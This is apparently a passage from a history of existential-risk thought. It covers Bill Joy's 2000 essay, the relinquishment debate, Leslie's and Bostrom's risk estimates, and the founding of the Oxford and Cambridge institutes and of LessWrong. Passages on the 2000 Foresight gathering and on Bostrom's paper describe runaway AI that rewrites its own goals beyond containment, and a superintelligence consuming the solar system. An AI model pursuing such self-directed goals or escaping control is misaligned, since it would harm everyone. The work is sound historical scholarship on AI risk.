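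This part of the argument applies well to engineered plagues, because one biologist with a grudge might be enough to cause one, but it applies badly to robots. Moravec's robots replace people because ordinary companies find them profitable. So Joy had joined two arguments, one about what a few malicious or careless people might do and another about what competition might do even when everyone behaves sensibly. Measures against the first danger would do little about the second. Joy seems to have moved some way towards the second argument. Later in 2000 he told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen.

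Joy based his date of 2030 for intelligent robots on hardware alone. He admitted that his work designing chips and software had never felt to him like designing an intelligent machine. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, replied that chips can get faster without machines getting smarter, let alone copying themselves. He argued, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quoted on its news site, that people should wait for evidence of the danger before giving up AI research.

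Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success. He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, and so he expected the future to go worse than its enthusiasts imagined. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, found similar evidence reassuring. In a letter in the *Rants & Raves* section of Wired that July, she pointed out that word processors still had bugs and that her health insurer needed four people to process a $50 claim, so Joy's apocalypse must be a long way off. They could both be right, because if people are bad at building complicated systems, they will take longer to build dangerous machines but will also be less able to control them.

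Joy considered two ways of living with the dangers. People could move into space, but most would have to stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Or they could build defences, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed to protect the living world from runaway replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the living world instead, as a real immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against genetic engineering and robotics would come too late or be as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

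That left what he called *relinquishment*, which meant that people would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had concluded that such weapons would take enormous effort to invent but would then be easy for anyone to copy. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

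Joy knew that companies would be harder to police than armies. He wanted inspectors to check computer networks as well as buildings, with new protection for the trade secrets they would see. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an oath like the one doctors take. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Biological weapons are a weaker precedent for giving up a technology than Joy suggested. The 1972 treaty banning them has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty also banned something hardly any company wanted to sell, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were expected to bring cures for diseases and cheap goods for everyone.

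### Very little about what machines would want

Compared with Good's and Vinge's writing, little of Joy's essay concerns AI as such. Joy came closest to describing an intelligence explosion in a sentence about an intelligent robot that could make "evolved copies of itself". He did not ask whether each copy would be better at designing the next one, or how fast that might go. He used the word "superintelligent" only when quoting Moravec. He also did not ask what goals such a robot would have. He put Asimov's Three Laws in a footnote, and mentioned robots that escape their makers' ethical constraints as a staple of science fiction.

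In Joy's essay, robots are dangerous because they multiply and compete, so choosing their aims more carefully would not make them safe. Readers who accepted his argument would want to stop the research, and the essay doesn't suggest that anyone could work on making intelligent machines friendly. Joy also worried that people who moved their minds into machines would stop being human.

Joy cited Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and the philosopher John Leslie, as well as Thoreau, Nietzsche, the Dalai Lama and several novelists. He did not mention Turing, Wiener, Good, Minsky or Vinge, nor Hugo de Garis, who had been giving a similar warning for more than ten years. He quoted *Darwin Among the Machines* by the historian George Dyson, who had taken the title from Samuel Butler's letter of 1863.

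The omissions annoyed people who had been discussing these dangers for years. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance". More wrote that a little research would have shown Joy that Extropians and other transhumanists had already addressed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) wrote that some people had noticed the dangers much earlier than 1998, possibly because they weren't busy building a successful computer company.

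More was broadly right, but he was careless too. He wrote that Joy's alarm began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, but Kurzweil had been arguing with Searle. He also complained that Joy gave the Foresight Institute no credit for its years of work, though Joy had described the institute and Drexler's purpose in founding it.

Joy had expected the complaint. He wrote in the essay that people kept telling him experts had covered all this before and that his arguments were "already old hat". He replied by asking whether any of it had reached people, claiming to have an audience rather than to have been first.

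### The case against relinquishment, and Joy's answers

The most common objection was that relinquishment could not work. More wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power, and that forcing them to would be worse than the danger. Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, wrote to Wired that only "an intrusive totalitarian solution globally" could seriously delay these technologies.

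Others argued that stopping the research would make people less safe. If responsible researchers stopped, Kurzweil wrote, the work would go underground, and terrorists and other reckless people would have a monopoly on it. Glenn Reynolds, a member of the Foresight Institute's board, thought that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might arrive before the defences against them. In that case, slowing everything down would only leave people unprotected for longer.

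Joy answered that attackers would keep the advantage. He told Walker that defenders have to stop every attack, including new kinds, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. He had made the same point in public on 1 April 2000, at a Stanford symposium on whether robots would replace humanity. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist close to Drexler, called there for more research into whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. Joy asked him whether biological weapons favoured attack or defence. Merkle replied, "I'm not sure," according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*.

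It was a good question, but it doesn't prove Joy's case. If attackers have the advantage, defence is a poor plan, but so is a treaty that some people secretly break. The more right Joy is about attack and defence, the more serious the objection that relinquishment disarms only the honest.

More also thought relinquishment was immoral. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. Joy, he said, had made relinquishment seem a small sacrifice by leaving out everyone who would die of diseases that the technologies might cure. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. The comparison fails under the definition of existential risk, though, because individual deaths leave later generations to continue humanity and extinction does not. More also wrote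 that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate as a goal.

Kurzweil was the critic whose views were closest to Joy's. He said that in debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He agreed with Joy that some relinquishment was right, but disagreed about how much. He thought abandoning all of nanotechnology was hopeless because almost every industry was making things smaller. He quoted "one observer" at length to show how closely the good and bad parts of technology were connected, and only afterwards revealed that the observer was Kaczynski again.

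He proposed a "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, researchers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. In Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, a nanomachine would have to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer, so it could not multiply if it escaped. This would help against accidents, but it would not stop somebody who deliberately left the safeguard out.

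Kurzweil took some comfort from the limited damage done by computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He put that damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. But that ratio is reassuring only if people can recover from any single failure. Kurzweil replied that people would defend themselves much harder against something lethal. They probably would, but their experience with computer viruses came from many outbreaks that everyone survived.

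John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and his co-author Paul Duguid objected to the way Joy made forecasts. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised every home its own nuclear power plant while pessimists expected an atomic apocalypse. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accepted that the new technologies posed a profound challenge, but blamed "tunnel vision" for making the resulting future seem unavoidable. They argued that people who predict a technology's future forget that society changes its course. Joy could fairly have answered that relinquishment would be one way for society to change it.

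Virginia Postrel of *Reason* magazine also published a rebuttal. The Foresight Institute's news site called it concise and eloquent, and complained that she wouldn't get a tenth of Joy's media coverage.

### Who paid attention

The essay received a lot of press coverage. *Wired* reported that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had treated it as a landmark, and that the London *Times* had reported comparisons with the letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. *Wired* was praising its own cover story, but others also noticed the attention it was getting. Karin (2000), who directed a national partnership of computing centres, wrote in July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had been on CNN. Dixon (2000) wrote in *Manifest Technology* that by October Joy was giving a talk or writing an article on the subject at least once a week.

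Two Nobel laureates wrote to *Wired* that they shared Joy's concern. One of them was Harold Kroto, whose discovery of a new form of carbon had helped launch nanotechnology. The Los Angeles branch of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave Joy an award, and the head of the American Academy promised "serious studies" of the issues he had raised. But not everyone who took the essay seriously was worried about AI. Rich Gold, a manager at Xerox's research centre, found robots "less worrisome" than genetic engineering, which he wanted people to treat as they treat plutonium.

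Joy's own industry was much less interested. On 5 April 2000, *Wired*'s news service ran an article headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'". Early in 2001 the roboticist Manuela Veloso, who was on a panel with Joy, told him, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory", according to a press report that reached the Extropians list. Joy said that year that the technology industry had hardly responded. He stayed at Sun until 2003, and neither the company nor its rivals are known to have relinquished anything because of him.

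### What changed in Washington

Joy's essay had its clearest effects on nanotechnology. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted how often the word appeared in a large database of the popular press. The count rose slowly through the 1990s to 183 in 1999, more than doubled to 423 in 2000, and passed 1,750 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz thought the essay might have mattered about as much as the other obvious cause, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that began the same year with $270 million. Because the two came within months of each other, their effects can't be separated using the counts. Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey*, about a swarm of predatory nanorobots, increased the count further from late 2002.

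Bennett and Sarewitz found that officials had committed the government to paying for research on nanotechnology's social effects from the start of the initiative, not in response to Joy's warning. They were copying the Human Genome Project, which had had a similar programme for a decade. They were also following 1999 advice from the presidential committee that Joy co-chaired, which had recommended studying the social effects of information technology. So Joy may have done as much for this research on the committee as he did with the essay. The research was never extensive. In the first four years, the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on it, out of roughly $750 million for nanotechnology.

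The essay left more of a mark on Congress. On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The four witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, but not Joy. The committee's briefing paper, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), noted that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction, but it credited him with energising the debate. The committee's staff gave more space to ordinary questions, such as whether very small particles might be poisonous.

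Congress passed a nanotechnology law at the end of 2003. It required the nanotechnology programme to consider, among other concerns, the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Bennett and Sarewitz traced the phrase to a single representative, and they read the law's provisions on social effects as a response to the debate that had grown since about the time of Joy's essay. But most of the law was about speeding up nanotechnology.

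In reaction to Joy's essay, leading nanotechnologists set out to show that self-copying nanomachines were impossible, and largely succeeded in keeping them out of mainstream discussion. Bennett and Sarewitz suspected, though they called it speculation, that the scientists did this because Joy had a strong case for stopping some research if such machines were possible, and they found that unthinkable. The scientists also had technical reasons for their doubts, so this account of their motives may be wrong.

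### The meeting in Palo Alto

People who already worried about superintelligence noticed the essay at once. On 14 March 2000, members of the Extropians list were discussing it under the heading "Luddites are everywhere!". More told them he was on a private *Wired* mailing list with Joy and offered to pass on their comments. Ken Clements, who had just read the essay, expected it to be "a watershed event".

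Two months later, Joy and some of these people attended "Confronting Singularity", a Foresight Institute gathering held in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May. Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, sent the Extropians a copy of an announcement that named Joy, Drexler and Minsky among those coming, and expected Yudkowsky to be there as well. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), a page of photographs from the event, shows Joy. The conversation that led to the Singularity Institute also took place at a Foresight gathering that May.

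This is the closest known connection between Joy and the founding of the AI-risk community, but the dates make it weaker evidence than it first appears. The registration page, Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity"* (2000), offered a discount to people who signed up by 1 March, about two weeks before the Extropians were discussing the essay, so the institute had almost certainly planned the meeting by then. The organisers might have heard Joy's views privately, but the Singularity was Vinge's subject, and Joy never used the word in his essay.

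The Foresight Institute's list of sessions, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), shows Joy's influence. Participants would discuss whether to embrace new technologies or relinquish some of them. Joy was tentatively listed to help lead a session on whether anyone debugging a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic Oath. That oath resembles the one he had proposed in *Wired*.

The sessions on AI went well beyond Joy's essay. Peter Voss, an AI developer, proposed one on "run-away AI", which would redesign itself and reprogram its own main goals. He found it hard to see how people could contain or outsmart such a machine, and asked whether anyone could predict or guide its goals. Nick Bostrom was to help lead another, on whether an AI that improved itself would quickly reach superintelligence or run into diminishing returns. Both questions could have come from the Extropians'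 debates of 1998.

Joy's essay did affect the institute's work on nanotechnology. The institute's members had been drafting safety guidelines since a workshop in February 1999, and were still debating whether these were ready to publish when the essay appeared. They then revised the guidelines and prepared to put them on the web for public comment, perhaps sooner than they otherwise would have.

The Singularity Institute's original aim counts against the idea that Joy inspired it. He wanted people to stop research that might lead to intelligent robots, while the institute's founders wanted to build superintelligence sooner. They might have been reacting against him, as More openly was in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), the press release he sent out the day before the gathering. But Yudkowsky had been urging people to hurry towards the Singularity since 1996, so he would very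 likely have founded the institute at about the same time without the essay.

Bostrom cited the essay in his 2002 paper on existential risks, but he had been writing about superintelligence since at least 1998. The astronomer Martin Rees cited it in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. The essay more plausibly influenced the community through Rees, because he came from outside the transhumanist circle and later helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Rees could have learned elsewhere that humanity might destroy itself. Joy had taken one of his figures for the risk of extinction from a book that John Leslie published in 1996.

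## Existential risk as a university subject, from John Leslie to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes

John Leslie, the source of one of Joy's figures, was a professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada. While Good, Vinge and the Extropians had started with intelligent machines and concluded that these might kill everyone, Leslie and the writers before him started with the possibility of human extinction, mostly from nuclear weapons, and considered machines only later.

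In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They mainly feared radioactive dust. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, describes how the fear changed in the early 1980s, when some scientists came to think that burning cities might put enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. They called this *nuclear winter*. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on the calculations, announced the danger in a popular magazine in October 1983, before the results appeared in *Science*. He wrote that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species".

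Sagan also estimated that extinction would prevent the births of about 500 trillion people who might otherwise be born if humanity survived on earth for another ten million years.

### Parfit and the last 1%

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99% than between the two wars. If only deaths count, they are right, because going from peace to 99% kills ninety-nine times as many people as going from 99% to 100%. Parfit believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

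Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of people, because the survivors of the second war could still have a very long future. The earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old. This argument assumes that the surviving 1% could rebuild. If they couldn't, the difference between the two wars would be much smaller than he suggested.

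Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mind the loss of so much future happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mind because the highest achievements probably lie in the future. Parfit himself had argued earlier in the book against the view that only the quantity of happiness matters. His comparison is about nuclear war, but it applies equally to any other cause of extinction.

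### Leslie's 30%

Leslie's book, *The End of the World*, came out in March 1996. A month earlier, in *The end is nigh*, an essay for a general academic audience, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had first put the risk of humanity dying out within five centuries at about 5%. This was a "guesstimate" based on nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway warming, new diseases and some stranger dangers. He then raised it to 40% because of the *doomsday argument*, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s. In the book he was slightly more optimistic and put the chance of survival at perhaps 70%, the source of the often-quoted 30% risk of extinction.

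The doomsday argument starts from the fact that about one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today will have a fairly ordinary place in its history. If humanity lasts for many more centuries, they will have been among the first ten-thousandth of all humans, and if it settles the galaxy, perhaps the first ten-millionth. Leslie argued that people should hesitate to believe they are so exceptional when early extinction would make their position ordinary.

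Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong this argument would be if taken literally. A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Someone's chance of living now is a thousand times higher if people alive today are a tenth of all humans than if they are a ten-thousandth, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, or a 98% risk of early extinction. To get from 5% to 40%, Leslie needed to multiply the odds by only about 13, so he must have given the argument a small part of its full force. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) wrote of people accepting it "even in a weakened form". His 30% therefore depends on guesses about both the dangers and how far to trust the argument.

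Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, criticized the book's method in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). After two chapters of careful detail on the risks, he complained, Leslie reported only what he "feels inclined to say", when an actuary would have combined the separate risks mathematically. The complaint is fair, although combining guesses more carefully would not have made the guesses themselves more accurate. Nick Bostrom, who knew the doomsday argument well, concluded that it might be sound in theory but that it was a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual situation.

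Leslie also worried about machines. He thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, and that ordinary full-sized computers were "the main threat in the near future", because they helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might fail catastrophically. He added that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans within a century, and that several of them thought it might be good if computers then replaced everybody. Leslie wrote that at least one expert, whom he did not name, had announced that he was working towards this. Hans Moravec fits the description fairly well. Like Good in 1970, Leslie doubted that such computers would be conscious. If they were not, replacing humans with them would leave nobody whose life was worth living.

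Leslie also counted a philosophical doctrine among the threats to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Many philosophers taught that people who will never exist can't have a right to be born, so extinction would wrong nobody.

### Bostrom gives the subject a name

In April 2001 Bostrom, who was then teaching at Yale, presented a paper on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He announced a draft to the Extropians list on 12 May (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). He also offered it to the Foresight Institute's readers in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'". This wording suggests that he regarded the term as his own, and nobody seems to have used it in this sense before him. Bostrom (2009) wrote that the paper introduced the concept. The journal that printed the final version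 had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached the definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). He called a risk *endurable* if its victims could recover or cope, and *terminal* if it would kill them or permanently cripple their lives.

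| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A conventional world war falls in the bottom left corner, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so pushed history's worst violence into a lesser category. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk could still be extremely serious, but the remark about ripples understandably annoyed people.

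Bostrom also counted risks that later proved impossible, arguing that people have to decide based on what they know at the time. He considered the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk, because some of the scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

He then divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A *bang* is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. In a *crunch*, people survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with much greater intellects and much longer lives. For example, civilisation might collapse after using up the easily reached coal and oil, and never recover. In a *shriek*, posthumans appear but achieve only a tiny part of what would be desirable, perhaps because a single uploaded mind has taken over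 the world and arranged it to suit itself. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything worth having, perhaps because those who spend time on art or play can't compete with those who don't.

Bostrom built transhumanism into his definition of existential risk by including the "crunch", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. He put this outcome in the same category as extinction, though someone content for humans to remain as they are would hardly call it a catastrophe. Under his definition, permanently giving up the technologies needed to become posthuman could itself be an existential disaster.

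### Where superintelligence ranked

Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability, but warned that he meant the order mainly to start a discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off. Engineered disease was fifth, and asteroids and runaway global warming came last.

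In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky had called this kind of mistake "subgoal stomp", and Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2001 work for further analysis. Bostrom had not worried much about such mistakes in 1998, but by 2001 he considered them one of the likelier ways for humanity to die out.

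The example doesn't quite fit Bostrom's own definition, because the machine would be intelligent life that originated on earth. He would presumably answer that using the solar system for arithmetic wastes nearly all of that life's potential. But if the machines led rich lives, as Hugo de Garis hoped his artilects would, the definition of a bang would not cover the death of every human being. Most definitions of existential risk now refer to "humanity" instead, which avoids this difficulty.

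For superintelligence in general, Bostrom cited three works by Moravec, Vinge's 1993 paper, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Hanson's symposium and an article of his own. He cited neither Good nor de Garis. He mentioned Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* only to say that a war between people and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely. He said in a note that Joy's essay had drawn attention to some of the risks, and he also thanked Joy for discussions.

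He relied on Leslie for extinction in general, calling his book excellent, and Leslie had commented on the paper. Its 104 references do not include Parfit or Sagan. Parfit's comparison does not appear in the paper that gave the field its name, though histories of the field often begin with it. On this evidence, the subject combined Leslie's catalogue of disasters with the Extropians' arguments about AI, and people may have recognised Parfit as a predecessor only later.

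Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not calculate this figure. Besides his list of dangers, he considered indirect evidence, such as the lack of any sign of aliens. One explanation is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves once they have advanced technology. Another is that intelligent life hardly ever evolves, which would be much better news, and he thought the evidence was consistent with this second explanation.

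Bostrom's 25%, Leslie's 30% and the 50% that the astronomer Martin Rees gave in *Our Final Century* (2003) are estimates of different things, though people sometimes quote them together as if they were the same. Leslie estimated the chance of extinction within five hundred years, and Rees the chance that civilisation would survive the 21st century. Bostrom gave no deadline and included outcomes in which nobody dies. None of the three figures is for AI alone.

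### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Like Joy's critics, Bostrom doubted that bans would work. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology that promised large profits, especially if developing it didn't require rare materials or large factories. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer can work despite a few violations because each does little harm, but a single violation of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

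But Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. *Differential technological development*, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's selective support, means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, for example, people would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back work on weapons. Like Joy, Bostrom expected a destructive nanobot to be easier to build than a defence against it. He concluded that people should start developing the defence first, whereas Joy had wanted them to give up the technology.

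But if dangerous nanotechnology were about to spread, he wanted countries to agree on strict temporary limits, and he thought they might have to attack a country that refused to join.

But people can't always tell in advance which technologies are protective. Bostrom himself described how Australian researchers, trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones.

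Another difficulty is that Bostrom wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence, although it was fourth on his list of ways humanity could be destroyed. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by quickly designing defences against nanobots. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought superintelligence should come first. This resembles Yudkowsky's case for hurrying, with the risks stated more plainly. But Bostrom did not weigh the possibility that people would be better prepared for superintelligence if it came later. If the main risk is that programmers will choose the wrong goals, a few more decades spent studying the problem might be worth more than an early start.

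### Why a tiny reduction in risk can count for so much

Bostrom ended the paper with *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that people acting for humankind as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he gave figures that show why someone might put this goal above nearly everything else.

Beard and Torres summarise the calculation. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, may contain about 10^13 stars. If the region around each star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people in every century. Suppose that a project lowers the risk of extinction by just one in a hundred million, or 10^-8. Its expected value, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, is

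10^23 × 10^-8 = 10^15 lives

for a single century of that future. This is more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. Even if humanity had only a one in a million chance of ever settling the supercluster, the project would still be worth a billion lives. Nor does the argument need space travel. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people, all of them on earth, the same project would be worth five million lives.

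The main objection is that these people don't exist, and if humanity dies out they never will, so they will have lost nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". On his view, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the 10^23 people who would never be born don't add to the loss.

Parfit's second group offers a reply, because people who care about science, art or justice can regret losing them without adding up anyone's happiness. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, claimed that "many theories of value" imply that even fairly small reductions in risk have enormous expected value. The second group's reply shows that extinction would be worse than a count of the dead suggests. But it doesn't establish how much worse, and without a number for the value of all future art and science,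 nobody can show that a one in a hundred million chance of saving them outweighs saving a million lives now.

Nobody can measure a change in risk of one in a hundred million either, so almost anyone could claim to have achieved one, and a project might just as easily raise the risk by that much. People who accept something like Bostrom's 25% don't need to rely on such tiny probabilities. A one in four chance of disaster within their lifetimes would alarm even people who cared only about themselves and their children. Their case then depends on whether the 25% is roughly right and how soon the disaster is likely to come.

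### Salaries at Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom had been trying to make such questions academically respectable for some time. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they meant to be more scholarly than the Extropians, but it could not give people jobs.

In 2005 the computer entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the university's largest gift at the time. According to *the misfit prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, the story goes that Bostrom had talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism, and that Martin was "blown away". A small part of the gift founded the Future of Humanity Institute, with Bostrom as its director. That money paid for a few people for three years, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. One of the first was Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew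 from the Extropians. Both men had argued about Vinge in their spare time in 1998.

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Global catastrophic risks include disasters that humanity would survive as well as those it wouldn't. Most of the contributors wrote about familiar dangers such as volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war, but Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI, which put his argument in an academic book alongside the work of established scientists.

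The institute also held a conference on global catastrophes that year and informally asked the experts there about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their estimate was 19%. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, and Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* advises taking the figure "with a grain of salt".

Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees founded with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Rees had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and his involvement made it much harder to dismiss the subject as a hobby of transhumanists. A year later Bostrom published his case for preventing existential risk in *Global Policy*, a journal for scholars of government.

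University standing helped most with reputation. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* called the Oxford institute "one of the world's leading think tanks" on subjects such as existential risk and the future of AI. University standing also gave a few people time for long projects, including Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But it did not make the probability estimates more reliable, since they were still the guesses of a small group, some of whom had known one another since the 1990s. It also did not bring in the people who were building AI. The Oxford institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and both institutes treated AI as one danger among several.

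Oxford did not give the Future of Humanity Institute a secure home. The institute's faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute shut on 16 April 2024, saying it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. In its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) blamed a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" (quoted in the Oxford Times), but acknowledged that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete.

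Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" but gave no reason for it. It thanked the researchers and expected others at the university to continue working on "this emerging field". *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, remarked that the statement did little to explain what had happened. The freeze started two years before ChatGPT's release, so the trouble began before the publicity about AI that followed.

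## LessWrong, effective altruism and the donors, 2006 to 2021

In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had posted on the Extropians list, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000. This was a large gift for an organisation whose entire 2009 budget was $541,080.

Thiel also helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that the institute organised with Stanford University in 2006. The institute held a Summit every year until it sold the event in December 2012. The Summits brought in technologists, professors and rich people who would not have joined a mailing list. Most attendees came to hear about the future in general, and some speakers disagreed with the institute about AI. Ray Kurzweil, for example, thought safety depended more on transparency and strong institutions than on designing a machine with the right goals.

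### How essays on rationality led to AI

In November 2006 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog about mistakes in reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily until 2009, on subjects from probability to quantum mechanics. His essays, known as the Sequences, became the starting material for LessWrong, a site where readers could post their own essays.

Yudkowsky wanted people to reason well partly because he expected no second chance with a self-improving AI. His earlier essays also led readers to give up the usual reasons for dismissing his view of AI before they reached the essays on that subject. Readers learned that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, that an idea can sound absurd and still be true, and that they shouldn't assume every mind would have human motives.

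Each of these lessons is sound, but sometimes an idea seems absurd because it is wrong. People who train themselves to ignore a sense of absurdity will probably accept some bad ideas along with the good ones.

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Hanson opened by pointing out that companies already use tools to improve other tools, and that sometimes the tools improve each other. No toolmaker has taken over the economy this way, and he doubted that a single AI project would.

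By 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley. LessWrong's readers far outnumbered the institute's staff, and Yudkowsky was attracting more with a very popular work of Harry Potter fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic.

### The meeting with effective altruism

Holden Karnofsky, a LessWrong reader, had left a hedge fund in 2007 to start GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld. GiveWell looked for charities that could prove they did a lot of good for each dollar, such as those that hand out mosquito nets. Its donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In the GiveWell post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky told them that everything he knew about the issue came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He added that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors but would attend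 that year's Summit.

This is good evidence that the people who later funded work on AI risk heard about it through the blogs, because Karnofsky wrote it at the time and had no reason to flatter the bloggers.

LessWrong's readers were becoming interested in charity too. In 2010 the site published an article in favour of giving generously and effectively, then held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Philosophers in Oxford started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Both had full-time staff by 2012, and the name "effective altruism" became widely used in 2013.

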